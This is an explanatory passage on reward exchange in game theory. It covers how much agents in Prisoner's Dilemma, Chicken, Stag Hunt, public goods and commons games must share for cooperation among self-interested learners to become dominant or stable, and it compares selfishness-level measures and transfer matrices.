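# How much reward exchange makes cooperation stable among self-interested learners

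## Social dilemmas, reward exchange and what counts as stable cooperation

A social dilemma is a situation in which each participant gains by acting selfishly, but all do better if none act selfishly. The textbook example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator earns nothing. If both defect, each earns 1. Defecting earns one point more whatever the partner does (4 against 3, or 1 against 0), so two self-interested agents both defect and earn 1 each instead of 3.

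Now suppose the two agents sign a binding agreement before they play: each keeps 70 per cent of its earnings and gives 30 per cent to the other. Under mutual cooperation each still earns 3, because the two transfers cancel. An agent that defects against a cooperator keeps 2.8 of its 4 and receives nothing from the other, which is less than the 3 it would have earned by cooperating. An agent that cooperates with a defector earns nothing in the game but receives 1.2 of the defector's 4, which is more than the 1 it would have earned by also defecting.

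If each agent keeps a fraction *s* of its reward, cooperating is better than defecting when 3 > 4*s* if the other agent cooperates, and when 4(1 − *s*) > 1 if the other defects. Both inequalities simplify to *s* < 3/4. At exactly three quarters, an agent does equally well either way, and above that defecting is better. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023, published in a journal as *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*) call the arrangement reward exchange and the limiting fraction the symmetrical self-interest level of the game, *s\**. A high *s\** means that agents need only a small stake in one another's success for cooperation to be the better choice.

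### Which games are social dilemmas

A payoff, or reward, is the number that an outcome yields to an agent and that the agent tries to make as large as it can. Total welfare is the sum of everyone's payoffs. Willis and colleagues count a game as a social dilemma if it meets three conditions for every agent:

- total welfare is higher when the agent cooperates than when it defects, whatever the others do;
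- the agent itself can earn more by defecting;
- the agent prefers the outcome in which all cooperate to the one in which all defect.

Social dilemmas can be strict or partial, depending on when a player gains by defecting. In a strict dilemma, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives a player a higher reward whatever the others do. In a partial dilemma, defecting gives a higher reward against some of the other players' choices and a lower reward against others. The usual examples are Chicken and Stag Hunt.

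| Outcome for the agent | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| It defects alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| It cooperates alone | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both defect | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In all three games, an agent gets 3 when its partner cooperates, plus a bonus of 1 under a condition that depends on the game. The bonus is for defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma, for choosing differently from the partner in Chicken, and for choosing the same as the partner in Stag Hunt. In Chicken, an agent gains by defecting against a cooperator but not against another defector. In Stag Hunt, it gains by defecting only against another defector, so it defects only because it expects its partner to. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) follows custom in calling the motive in Chicken greed and the motive in Stag Hunt fear. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives.

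The condition on total welfare excludes some versions of Chicken. If the bonus rises from 1 to 2, a lone defector earns 5 and a lone cooperator 2, for a total of 7, while two cooperators earn only 6 between them. *Social efficiency deficit deciphers social dilemmas* shows that full cooperation stops being best for the group once the bonus exceeds half the payoff from mutual cooperation. Other authors still call such games social dilemmas, but Willis and colleagues do not, because the agents then have a second problem, agreeing on who should defect. Which games meet the condition also depends on measuring welfare as a sum. If the group's welfare were that of its worst-off member, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt would both fail, since an agent that starts cooperating with a defector drops from 1 to 0.

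### The exchange formula

With *n* agents, each keeps the fraction *s* of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the other *n* − 1. What agent *i* ends up with is

*r*ᵢ′ = *s* · *r*ᵢ + (1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1) · (the sum of the other agents' rewards).

Agents share losses by the same rule. The formula moves reward around without creating or destroying any, so total welfare stays what it was.

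At *s* = 1, agents share nothing. At *s* = 1/*n*, each agent receives an equal share of the total reward, so it gains from anything that raises the total, as cooperation does by definition. Some amount of exchange therefore resolves every social dilemma of this kind, and *s\** lies between 1/*n* and 1. How far it lies above 1/*n* depends on how much a defector gains and how much the others lose as a result. Adding a constant to all payoffs, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change *s\**.

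### Exchange and altruism

An older way to give an agent a stake in others' success is to include their rewards in its objective. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) does this with agents that maximise a weighted average of their own reward and their partner's. If both agents give their own reward a weight of 0.7 and their partner's 0.3, each maximises the same expression as under exchange at *s* = 0.7, and so favours the same actions.

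The agents end up with different rewards, however. A prosocial agent that cooperates with a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma values the outcome at 1.2 but still receives 0 from the game, whereas under exchange it would receive 1.2. A designer who makes an agent prosocial changes what that agent wants, while an agent that signs away part of its reward changes what its partner wants. A purely selfish agent might therefore have reason to sign.

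Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, use an altruistic version of a game in which each player receives its own payoff plus α times total welfare. Willis and colleagues object that this does not explain where the additional reward comes from. The objection seems right as a point about interpretation, but it does not affect the mathematics. Apt and Schäfer show that dividing every payoff in the altruistic game by 1 + α*n*, where *n* is the number of players, restores the original total without changing the equilibria, and the rescaled game is a reward exchange.

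They also prove that four models of altruism from the literature convert into one another by simple formulas. The formulas are needed because each model uses a different number for the same arrangement. In one of the four, agents in effect contribute part of their rewards to a common pool, which is split equally among all of them, including the contributor. With two agents, an agent that contributes half its reward gets a quarter of that reward back, so "sharing half" in that model is the same as keeping three quarters here.

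### Self-interested learners

A self-interested learner is an agent that adjusts its behaviour from experience only to raise its own reward. It usually does this by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, receives rewards and revises its policy, its rule for choosing actions from what it observes. Such learners are independent when each revises its own policy and treats the other agents as a fixed part of its environment. Under reward exchange they are still self-interested, but each maximises its reward after transfers.

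Researchers mostly study these learners in Markov games, which unfold over many steps in a changing environment. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, pointed out that cooperation in these games is a property of whole policies, not single moves. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, therefore keep the three conditions given above (in the partial form) but apply them to cooperative and defecting policies instead of the actions used in the small games. An agent's payoff becomes its expected reward over the whole episode, with later rewards discounted.

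*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) lists three standard test games in which independent learners fail to cooperate. In Escape Room, some agents must give up reward to pull a lever so that others can leave. In Clean Up, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, which earns the cleaner nothing. In Commons Harvest, apples grow back only if agents leave some uneaten.

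### Three meanings of "stable"

How much agents must share depends on what one asks of cooperation. The weakest demand is that it be a Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions from which no agent gains by changing its own action alone. Apt and Schäfer use this standard. Their selfishness level is the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest total welfare becomes a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Stag Hunt scores zero, since an agent whose partner cooperates already prefers 4 to 3. (Readers of their paper should know that "stable" has a technical meaning there: it describes a welfare-maximising outcome from which no player gains by moving to another welfare-maximising outcome.)

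Willis and colleagues use a stricter standard, regarding a dilemma as resolved only when cooperation is dominant, meaning best for each agent whatever the others do. In Stag Hunt, a lone cooperator must then receive more from the defector, 3(1 − *s*), than the 1 it would earn by defecting too, which requires *s* < 2/3. Stag Hunt therefore needs no exchange under the Nash standard, but agents must exchange more than a third of their rewards under the dominance standard. The results differ because only dominance requires removing fear, the incentive to defect against a defector. In the other two example games, both standards give the same threshold for *s*, which is 3/4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2/3 in Chicken.

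Dominance is useful because an agent with a dominant strategy does not have to guess what the others will do. In a Nash equilibrium where everyone cooperates, an agent does well to cooperate if it trusts the others to do the same, but it may not if it doubts them. There may also be several equilibria. Willis and colleagues construct a three-player game, outside their own definition of a social dilemma, in which welfare is highest when exactly one player defects. If each player keeps three fifths of its reward, all three outcomes with a single defector are Nash equilibria. The players still cannot tell which of them should defect, and because the game is symmetric, no amount of equal exchange can resolve this.

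In the remaining sense, cooperation is stable if learners reach it and stay there. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that if independent learners settle on fixed, non-random strategies, those strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Which equilibrium they reach depends on where they start. In the Stag Hunt above, an agent that expects its partner to cooperate with probability *p* earns 4*p* on average by cooperating and 1 + 2*p* by defecting, so it cooperates only if *p* is above one half. If two agents both start with *p* below one half, each defects, sees the other defect and continues to defect, even though mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium. The starting points that lead to an outcome form its basin of attraction, and exchange can change the size of that basin at levels well below those that make cooperation dominant.

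A theorem connects the game-theoretic senses of stability with the learning sense. Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021), in *Survival of the strictest*, studied "follow the regularized leader", a broad family of learning rules in which each player favours the actions that have earned the highest payoffs so far, while smoothing the change from one round to the next. They proved that a Nash equilibrium is stable and attracting if and only if it is strict, meaning that any agent who deviates alone does strictly worse. The result holds even when players observe only their own payoffs. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (2025) proves the same equivalence for a version of these dynamics with random disturbances.

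At the threshold of *s* = 3/4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, every agent is indifferent between cooperating and defecting in every situation, so no outcome is strict and, by the theorem, none attracts learners. Slightly below 3/4, mutual cooperation is strict and the only equilibrium, but the guarantee applies only to learners that start close to that equilibrium. The guarantee is also limited to finite games and one family of learning rules, and deep reinforcement learning in a Markov game meets neither condition.

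Cooperation among learners does not prove that reward exchange caused it. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning can lead self-interested individuals to cooperate when they value the future enough relative to the immediate temptation. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of cooperation mechanisms for agents based on language models, stresses that repetition supports rational cooperation only if the players do not know when it will end. If they know which round is last, reasoning backwards from it reduces each round to a one-off game, and Willis and colleagues observe that *s\** is then the same as for a single round.

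### What the exchange takes for granted

Reward exchange assumes a common currency that agents can transfer to one another and all value equally. An example that Willis and colleagues use to discuss fairness also shows why this assumption matters. They multiply one player's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma by three, less a small amount so that cooperation still raises the total. Equal exchange then works only if both players give away about half of their rewards instead of a quarter. This answer is correct if the player with the tripled payoffs really has three times as much at stake, but wrong if its rewards were merely recorded in a smaller unit, and the payoff table would look the same in both cases.

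Rewards must also be observable, at least to whoever carries out the transfers, because 30 per cent of a reward cannot be transferred if its size is unknown. In a simulation, the programmer can read every reward. Mohamed and colleagues argue that outside simulation a reward is a private signal, and that autonomous vehicles from different manufacturers, for example, have no reason to report their objectives to one another. They propose that each agent learn a model of its own reward and apply it to the behaviour it observes in others. This can work for an agent built to care about others, which needs only an estimate of their rewards. It is less useful for exchange, where the estimate would determine how much the other agent must hand over. The difficulty is smaller where the rewards are money or goods.

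Finally, something has to enforce the agreement. Willis and colleagues mention legal contracts, smart contracts (code that runs automatically when set conditions are met) and agents that submit programs which can inspect one another before play. Experiments with learners usually build the enforcement into the reward. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), agents maximise their reward as modified by the contract, so they cannot break it. Voluntary payments are no substitute, because the same paper cites a proof that letting agents make gifts during play cannot change the Nash equilibria of a game. Once the partner has cooperated, a selfish agent gains nothing by paying, and a partner that foresees this will defect.

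## Computing the smallest equal share that makes cooperation pay

Anyone with the payoff table of a small game can compute *s\** by hand. When one agent switches from cooperating to defecting and the others' choices stay fixed, its own reward rises by some amount *a* and the other agents' combined reward falls by some amount *L*. These two numbers, calculated for each agent in turn, determine how much of its reward that agent can keep before it gains by defecting.

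Under reward exchange, the agent keeps a fraction *s* of its gain. It also receives (1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1) of every other agent's reward, so it bears that fraction of their loss. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

*s* · *a* ≤ (1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1) · *L*,

and solving for *s* gives

*s* ≤ *L* / (*L* + (*n* − 1)*a*).

Cooperation is dominant only if this holds whatever the others do. The full procedure is therefore:

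1. List every switch from cooperating to defecting, one for each agent and each combination of choices by the others.
2. Work out *a* and *L* for each, and cross out the switches where *a* is zero or negative.
3. Compute *L*/(*L* + (*n* − 1)*a*) for the rest.
4. Take the smallest result, which is *s\**.

Crossing out the switches that bring the agent no gain is safe because defecting in a social dilemma always lowers total welfare. If the others gain from such a switch, they gain less than the agent loses. An agent whose stake in itself is at least as large as its stake in each of the others will therefore not make it. Because defecting lowers total welfare, *L* is also larger than *a* in every remaining switch, so every bound is above 1/*n*.

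The three two-player games introduced earlier have two switches each:

| Game | Partner's choice | *a* | *L* | Largest *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperates | 1 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defects | 1 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Chicken | Cooperates | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Chicken | Defects | −1 | 4 | no limit |
| Stag Hunt | Cooperates | −1 | 4 | no limit |
| Stag Hunt | Defects | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |

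For any symmetric two-player dilemma, let *R* be each player's payoff when both cooperate, *P* the payoff when both defect, *T* the payoff for defecting alone and *S* the payoff for cooperating alone. The bound against a cooperating partner is (*R* − *S*)/(*T* − *S*), and the bound against a defecting partner is (*T* − *P*)/(*T* − *S*). *s\** is the smaller of the two.

### A game without a pattern

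Willis and colleagues constructed a three-player game whose payoffs follow no pattern. It has twelve switches, and five of them bring the defector a gain:

| Who defects | What the other two do | *a* | *L* | Largest *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | Player 2 defects, player 3 cooperates | 1 | 13 | 0.867 |
| Player 1 | Player 2 cooperates, player 3 defects | 7 | 8 | 0.364 |
| Player 1 | Both defect | 1 | 5 | 0.714 |
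| Player 2 | Both cooperate | 3 | 7 | 0.538 |
| Player 3 | Both cooperate | 5 | 8 | 0.444 |

The smallest bound is 8/22, or 0.364, which is the value that Willis and colleagues report. A single temptation of a single player sets the share for everyone. If player 1 did not gain so much by defecting alongside player 3, all three could keep 0.444 of their rewards. (Transfers that differ from pair to pair can make use of such differences between players, and equal exchange cannot.)

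With *n* agents, the list of switches has *n* · 2ⁿ⁻¹ entries, which is 12 for three agents and more than ten million for twenty. A symmetric game needs far fewer checks because only the number of other cooperators matters. Willis and colleagues build larger games by having every player play a two-player game against each of the others, with the same action in every game, and averaging the results. In their four-player Chicken, a player whose three partners all cooperate gains 1 by defecting and lowers their total reward by 2, so *s* can be at most 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4. If two of the three cooperate, the player gains only 1/3 and lowers their total reward by 8/3, which allows *s* up to 0.727. If one or none cooperates, the player gains nothing by defecting. The largest *s* that makes cooperation pay in every case is therefore 0.4.

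### At the threshold

Willis and colleagues define *s\** as the largest *s* at which cooperating is strictly better than defecting, but at *s\** itself the two are equally good, so agents must keep slightly less. The effect of keeping exactly *s\** depends on whether the tie occurs against a cooperating or a defecting partner. In Chicken, it occurs against a cooperating partner. At *s* = 2/3, a player with such a partner earns 3 whether it cooperates or defects. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium, but agents can drift away from it because either player can switch to defecting without earning less. In Stag Hunt, also at *s* = 2/3, the tie occurs against a defecting partner, where both actions earn 1. A player whose partner cooperates still earns 4 by cooperating and only 2 by defecting, so mutual cooperation is secure. But mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, and agents can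 stay stuck there.

### Public goods

In a public goods game, each of *n* players decides how much of their money to put in a common fund. The fund multiplies the contributions by *k* and splits the result equally among all players, whether they contributed or not. The multiplier lies between 1 and *n*, so each unit contributed raises the total but returns only *k*/*n* to the player who gave it.

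A player that withholds one unit gains *a* = 1 − *k*/*n*, and the others together lose *L* = (*n* − 1)*k*/*n*. Putting these into the formula gives *s\** = *k*/*n*. A shorter argument gives the same answer. A player that keeps a unit retains only *s* of it after the exchange. If the player contributes the unit instead, everyone's reward rises by *k*/*n*, and exchanging equal amounts changes nothing, so the contributor also gains *k*/*n*. Contributing is therefore better whenever *s* is below *k*/*n*. With four players, each must keep less than half of its rewards if the fund doubles contributions, or less than three quarters if the fund triples them.

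Both *a* and *L* are proportional to the amount withheld, so the threshold is the same whether players can contribute any amount or only all or nothing.

### The selfishness level

Apt and Schäfer reach their measure from the same two numbers. When a player defects, it gains *a* and total welfare falls by *L* − *a*. A player that maximises its own payoff plus α times total welfare therefore has no reason to defect if *a* ≤ α(*L* − *a*), which means that α must be at least

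*a* / (*L* − *a*).

Apt and Schäfer call this ratio the appeal factor of the deviation. It is high when a deviation gains the player a lot and reduces the group's welfare only a little. To find the selfishness level, they take an outcome with the highest total welfare and find the largest appeal factor among the deviations from it that benefit the player who deviates. If several outcomes tie for the highest welfare, they consider only those that are stable in the technical sense mentioned earlier and use the one that gives the lowest result. The selfishness level is 1/2 for the Prisoner's Dilemma, 1 for Chicken and 0 for Stag Hunt.

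Apt and Schäfer also worked out the level for a Prisoner's Dilemma with *n* players, in which cooperating costs a player *c* and gives *b* to each of the others. A defector saves *c* and the others together lose *b*(*n* − 1), so the level is *c*/(*b*(*n* − 1) − *c*). It falls as the group grows, because each cooperator benefits more people at the same cost. For the public goods game, the level is (1 − *k*/*n*)/(*k* − 1), which rises towards 1/(*k* − 1) as the number of players grows and falls as the multiplier *k* increases. They point out that experimental economists have seen both effects in people, who contribute less in larger groups and more when the multiplier is high.

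The severity of the selfish outcome does not determine how much sharing a game needs. Apt and Schäfer prove that for any positive selfishness level and any ratio above 1, there is a Prisoner's Dilemma with that level in which the best outcome is that many times as good as the equilibrium outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, lowering the payoff for mutual defection from 1 to 0.1 makes the selfish outcome ten times worse, but the selfishness level stays at 1/2 and *s\** stays at 3/4 because the temptation to leave mutual cooperation does not change.

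### Converting between measures

A player with the objective "own payoff plus α times total welfare" gives its own payoff a weight of 1 + α, since its payoff is part of the total, and gives each other player's payoff a weight of α. These weights add up to 1 + *n*α. Dividing by that sum turns them into shares of a reward, and the player's own share is

*s* = (1 + α) / (1 + *n*α).

Converting in the other direction gives α = (1 − *s*)/(*ns* − 1). For the Prisoner's Dilemma, α = 1/2 gives *s* = 1.5/2 = 3/4, as expected. The conversion depends on the number of players, so the same α means much more sharing in a large group. At α = 1/2, each player keeps 75 per cent of their own reward with two players, 25 per cent with ten and 3 per cent with a hundred.

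The three other models of altruism that Apt and Schäfer convert into their own are those of Chen and Kempe (2008), of Chen, de Keijzer, Kempe and Schäfer (2011), and of Caragiannis and colleagues (2010). All four weights follow from *a* and *L*:

| Model | What each agent maximises | Equivalent *s* | Weight needed to stop a switch | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apt and Schäfer | own + α × total | (1 + α)/(1 + *n*α) | *a*/(*L* − *a*) | 1/2 |
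| Chen and Kempe | (1 − β) × own + β × average | 1 − β(*n* − 1)/*n* | *na*/(*L* + (*n* − 1)*a*) | 1/2 |
| Chen and colleagues | (1 − γ) × own + γ × total | 1/(1 + (*n* − 1)γ) | *a*/*L* | 1/3 |
| Caragiannis and colleagues | (1 − δ) × own + δ × others' total | (1 − δ)/(1 + (*n* − 2)δ) | *a*/(*L* + *a*) | 1/4 |

The weight γ is how much an agent values a point earned by another agent relative to one of its own. If defecting would gain an agent 1 point but take 3 from the others, the agent must value their points at least a third as much as its own to have no incentive to defect.

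Papers do not use the letters consistently. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) defines an "altruism level" with the objective in the third row of the table, but writes α for the weight. This gives the Prisoner's Dilemma an α of 1/3, while Apt and Schäfer's definition gives 1/2. If 1/3 were used as Apt and Schäfer's α, two agents would each keep 80 per cent of their rewards and would still defect.

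### Where the two criteria part

Apt and Schäfer's selfishness level and *s\** come from the same formula applied to different sets of deviations. The selfishness level considers only deviations from the best outcome, whereas *s\** requires cooperation to be dominant, so it also considers what an agent would do after others have defected. In the three-player game above, only players 2 and 3 gain by leaving full cooperation. The larger of their appeal factors is 5/3, which converts to *s* = 0.444. If the players keep between 0.364 and 0.444 of their rewards, full cooperation is an equilibrium, but player 1 would defect if it expected player 3 to do so.

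*The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas* (Roesch, Leonardos and Du, 2024) gives a formula for symmetric two-player games. Its first theorem states that the selfishness level is 0 when *T* ≤ *R*, as in Stag Hunt, and (*T* − *R*)/(2*R* − *T*) otherwise. The second expression is correct only if *S*, the lone cooperator's payoff, is 0. The general expression is (*T* − *R*)/(2*R* − *T* − *S*), because the denominator should be the fall in total welfare when one player defects. For the Chicken in this section, where *S* is 1, the published formula gives 1/2, but the correct value is 1. Subtracting *S* from all four payoffs before using the published formula also works, since this does not change the selfishness level.

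The other two theorems describe the game that results when each player's payoff includes exactly this multiple of total welfare. In Chicken, neither greed nor fear then gives a player a reason to defect. The same is true in the Prisoner's Dilemma if *P* ≤ *T* − *R* (again with *S* = 0). If *P* is larger, the modified game is a Stag Hunt, because this much altruism removes greed but not the fear of cooperating alone.

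In symmetric games, the bound from greed is (*R* − *S*)/(*T* − *S*) and the bound from fear is (*T* − *P*)/(*T* − *S*). The fear bound is smaller exactly when *P* − *S* exceeds *T* − *R*. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026), which studies a Prisoner's Dilemma between players who put some weight on each other's payoffs, also separates its results according to which of these two differences is larger.

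In the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, both differences equal 1 and the two criteria agree. If mutual defection gives each player 1.5 instead of 1, the selfishness level is still 1/2, which corresponds to keeping three quarters, but *s\** falls to 2.5/4, or 0.625. When the players keep 70 per cent, a defector earns 2.8 against a cooperator, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation, and a lone cooperator earns 1.2, less than the 1.5 from mutual defection. Each player therefore does best by matching the other, so cooperation depends on each trusting the other to cooperate.

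The definitions of a social dilemma also differ. Roesch and colleagues require mutual cooperation to have the highest total but allow games in which a lone cooperator lowers the total, which Willis and colleagues exclude. In a Stag Hunt, for example, suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 4, mutual defection gives each 2, a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The total is 4 when both defect and only 3 when one cooperates. The selfishness level is 0, but even a common team reward would not make cooperation dominant, because a player facing a defector would get 1.5 by cooperating and 2 by defecting.

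A standard between these two would require every equilibrium to have the highest total welfare. In the Stag Hunt with the original payoffs, this gives the same threshold as dominance, because mutual defection stops being an equilibrium once *s* is below 2/3. Apt and Schäfer considered this standard and did not find it promising, because often no finite α meets it. In one of their examples, two players earn 1 each if both choose A and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B is an equilibrium for any α, since neither player can raise either payoff by switching alone.

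For games with many steps, Roesch and colleagues propose computing the selfishness level at every state where two players face a dilemma, and taking the largest. As in the three-player game, the worst temptation determines the selfishness level of the whole game, even if players rarely face it.

### Why larger groups must share more

Dividing *L* by the number of other agents gives the average loss that a defector causes to each of them. If ℓ stands for this average, the threshold formula becomes

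*s* ≤ ℓ / (ℓ + *a*).

The number of agents no longer appears in the expression for *s\**. A larger group lowers *s\** only if it makes the average loss smaller relative to the defector's gain. This depends on the game, as three examples show. In the first two, an agent gives up 1 to cooperate. The others divide a benefit of 3 among them in the first game and receive 3 each in the second. The third example is the public goods game with a multiplier of 2.

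| Game | Quantity | 3 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A benefit of 3 divided among the others | *s\** | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| | *a*/*L* | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A benefit of 3 to each of the others | *s\** | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| | *a*/*L* | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.003 |
| Public good that doubles contributions | *s\** | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| | *a*/*L* | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

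In the first game, each agent needs to value another agent's point at a third of its own, however many others there are. With one other agent, the weights of 1 and 1/3 correspond to keeping three quarters of its reward and giving away one quarter. With 99 others, the weights add up to 34, so an agent keeps 1/34 of its reward. It still values each other agent's points at a third of its own, but it has to divide one reward among more agents. An altruistic agent does not have this problem, since it can care about a hundred others without giving away any of its reward.

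Willis and colleagues expect *s\** to fall as the number of players rises, other things being equal. It does in their games, because they hold the total benefit of cooperation constant. This resembles several boats dividing a fixed catch of fish. In the *n*-player Prisoner's Dilemma of Apt and Schäfer, each additional player also benefits from every cooperator, and the formula gives *s\** = *b*/(*b* + *c*) for a group of any size. This game resembles a river that one factory pollutes for every town downstream. A threshold measured with three agents is therefore little help in predicting the threshold for thirty unless we know how the harm from a single defection grows with the group.

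*s\** depends only on the average loss, so it is also unaffected by who bears that loss. Willis and colleagues describe a three-player game in which a cooperator gives 3 to one neighbour and nothing to the other. Its *s\** is 3/5, the same as if the cooperator had split the 3 between them. But when only one neighbour benefits, much of what the agents exchange goes to players whose choices do not affect them.

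### Games with an infinite selfishness level

Apt and Schäfer prove that any game with finitely many actions and a single best outcome has a finite selfishness level. The level can be infinite when players choose from a continuous range, as Apt and Schäfer show for three well-known economic models. In the tragedy of the commons, each player takes an amount *x* of a shared resource and receives *x*(1 − *X*), where *X* is the total taken by everyone. Total welfare is *X*(1 − *X*), which is highest when *X* is one half.

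Suppose two players each take a quarter, and one considers taking a small extra amount ε. Its own reward would rise by ε(1/4 − ε), while total welfare would fall by ε².

| Extra amount taken | Private gain | Fall in total welfare | Appeal factor | Largest *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.01 | 1.5 | 0.625 |
| 0.01 | 0.0024 | 0.0001 | 24 | 0.510 |
| 0.001 | 0.000249 | 0.000001 | 249 | 0.501 |

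As the extra amount shrinks, the private gain shrinks in proportion to it and the fall in total welfare shrinks in proportion to its square. Total welfare, like any smooth curve, is flat at its peak, so a small step away barely reduces it, but the player's own reward is still rising there. The player's gain and the other player's loss are therefore nearly equal. As *a* approaches *L*, the appeal factor grows without limit and the bound on *s* approaches 1/*n*.

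The algebra is nearly identical in Cournot competition, where firms decide how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Welfare here means the firms' combined profit, so cooperating means forming a cartel. In Bertrand competition, two firms set prices and the cheaper one makes all the sales. A firm that slightly undercuts its rival nearly doubles its own profit, while the loss in combined profit goes to zero as the undercut shrinks.

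A finite selfishness level can also depend on how finely a modeller divides the actions. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim a whole number from 2 to 100. If the claims are equal, both receive that amount. Otherwise, the lower claimant receives the lower claim plus a bonus *b*, and the higher claimant receives the lower claim minus *b*. Claiming 99 against 100 gains a player *b* − 1 and lowers the total by 2, so the selfishness level is (*b* − 1)/2. With a bonus of 2, this is 1/2. If players could claim in steps of 0.01, the level would be 99.5, which is 199 times as high.

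Apt and Schäfer conclude that in the tragedy of the commons, giving the players a stake in total welfare, however large, will not lead them to a best outcome. This is true for every finite α. As α grows, *s* approaches 1/*n* without reaching it, but reward exchange also allows *s* = 1/*n*. The players then share the total equally, and the best outcome is an equilibrium. An infinite selfishness level therefore means that players must pool their rewards completely to reach the exact optimum.

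### Partial sharing and partial cooperation

Agents can come close to the optimum without pooling their rewards completely. In the two-player commons with reward exchange, each player maximises *s* times its own reward plus 1 − *s* times the other's, and in equilibrium each takes *s*/(1 + 2*s*) of the resource. With no sharing, each takes a third and total welfare is 0.222, against a maximum of 0.25. If both keep three quarters of their rewards, each takes 0.3 and welfare rises to 0.24, which recovers 64 per cent of what the players lose through selfishness. If they keep 60 per cent, welfare is 0.248, which recovers 93 per cent of the loss. For such games, the threshold for perfect cooperation is a poor guide to how much sharing is worthwhile.

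As a remedy, Apt and Schäfer suggest describing a game by a function instead of a single number. For each α, the function gives the ratio of the highest possible welfare to the welfare of the best equilibrium. They leave the exact calculation for particular games to later work.

In other games, cooperation improves in steps. In their paper on Markov games, Willis and colleagues describe a public goods game in which each of *n* players has one dollar. The fund multiplies the first part of a player's contribution by *k*₁ and anything above that by a smaller number *k*₂. By the earlier argument, contributing each part is worthwhile when *s* is below that part's multiplier divided by *n*. If *s* lies between *k*₂/*n* and *k*₁/*n*, players contribute the first part and keep the rest. They contribute everything only if *s* is below *k*₂/*n*.

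Suppose there are five players, and the fund multiplies the first 50 cents each player contributes by 4 and the second 50 cents by 2. The two thresholds are then 0.8 and 0.4. Without exchange, nobody contributes and each player ends up with 1 dollar. If the players keep just under 80 per cent of their rewards, each contributes 50 cents and ends up with 2.50 dollars. If they keep less than 40 per cent, each contributes the full dollar and ends up with 3 dollars, the maximum. Giving away just over a fifth of their rewards therefore achieves three quarters of the possible improvement, while achieving all of it requires giving away more than three fifths.

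The threshold also depends on which actions are available. If the same five players could contribute only everything or nothing, the average multiplier would be 3 and the threshold 0.6. Players who keep half their rewards would then contribute the whole dollar and earn 3 each. If they could also contribute 50 cents, they would choose that instead and earn 2.50 each.

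## Finding the cheapest pattern of transfers between particular agents

Under equal exchange, each agent gives the same share of its reward to every other agent, including those whose choices never affect it. Agents that can choose whom they give to can often keep more. Willis and colleagues therefore also look for the largest share of its own reward that every agent can keep while some pattern of transfers still makes cooperation dominant. They call this share the game's general self-interest level, *g\**.

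### The transfer matrix

A reward transfer matrix, written **T**, is a table with one row and one column for each agent. The entry *t*ᵢⱼ in row *i* and column *j* is the fraction of agent *i*'s reward that goes to agent *j*, so the diagonal entries are the shares that agents keep. No entry can be negative, and each row adds up to 1 because each agent's whole reward is divided among the agents. The columns need not add up to 1. In the special case of equal exchange, every diagonal entry is *s* and every other entry is (1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1).

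To find what agent *i* ends up with, one reads down column *i*:

*r*ᵢ′ = *t*₁ᵢ*r*₁ + *t*₂ᵢ*r*₂ + … + *t*ₙᵢ*r*ₙ.

Willis and colleagues write this as **r′** = **Tr**, and the 2025 conference summary of *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* repeats the formula. But entry *i* of **Tr** uses row *i* of **T**, which lists the shares that agent *i* gives away. The shares it receives are in column *i*, so the correct formula is **r′** = **T**ᵀ**r**, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. The error makes no difference under equal exchange, where the swap leaves **T** unchanged, but it matters when transfers run in one direction. The method that Willis and colleagues use to find the best matrix correctly works with columns.

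### Two games with the same *s\** and different *g\**

Willis and colleagues compare two three-player versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In both, a player gives up 1 by cooperating and the others gain 3 in total. In the even version, each of the other two gains 1.5. In the ring version, one neighbour gains all 3. Player 1's cooperation benefits player 2, player 2's benefits player 3, and player 3's benefits player 1. Both games have an *s\** of 3/5.

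In the ring, player 2 is the only one that loses when player 1 defects, so it is the only one that needs to give player 1 a stake. Suppose each player keeps a fraction *g* of its reward and gives the rest to the player whose cooperation benefits it. If player 1 defects, it keeps *g* of the 1 it gains, and it loses 1 − *g* of the 3 that player 2 no longer earns. Cooperating is at least as good if *g* ≤ 3(1 − *g*), which gives *g\** = 3/4, the same as in the two-player game. The matrix is:

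| | To player 1 | To player 2 | To player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
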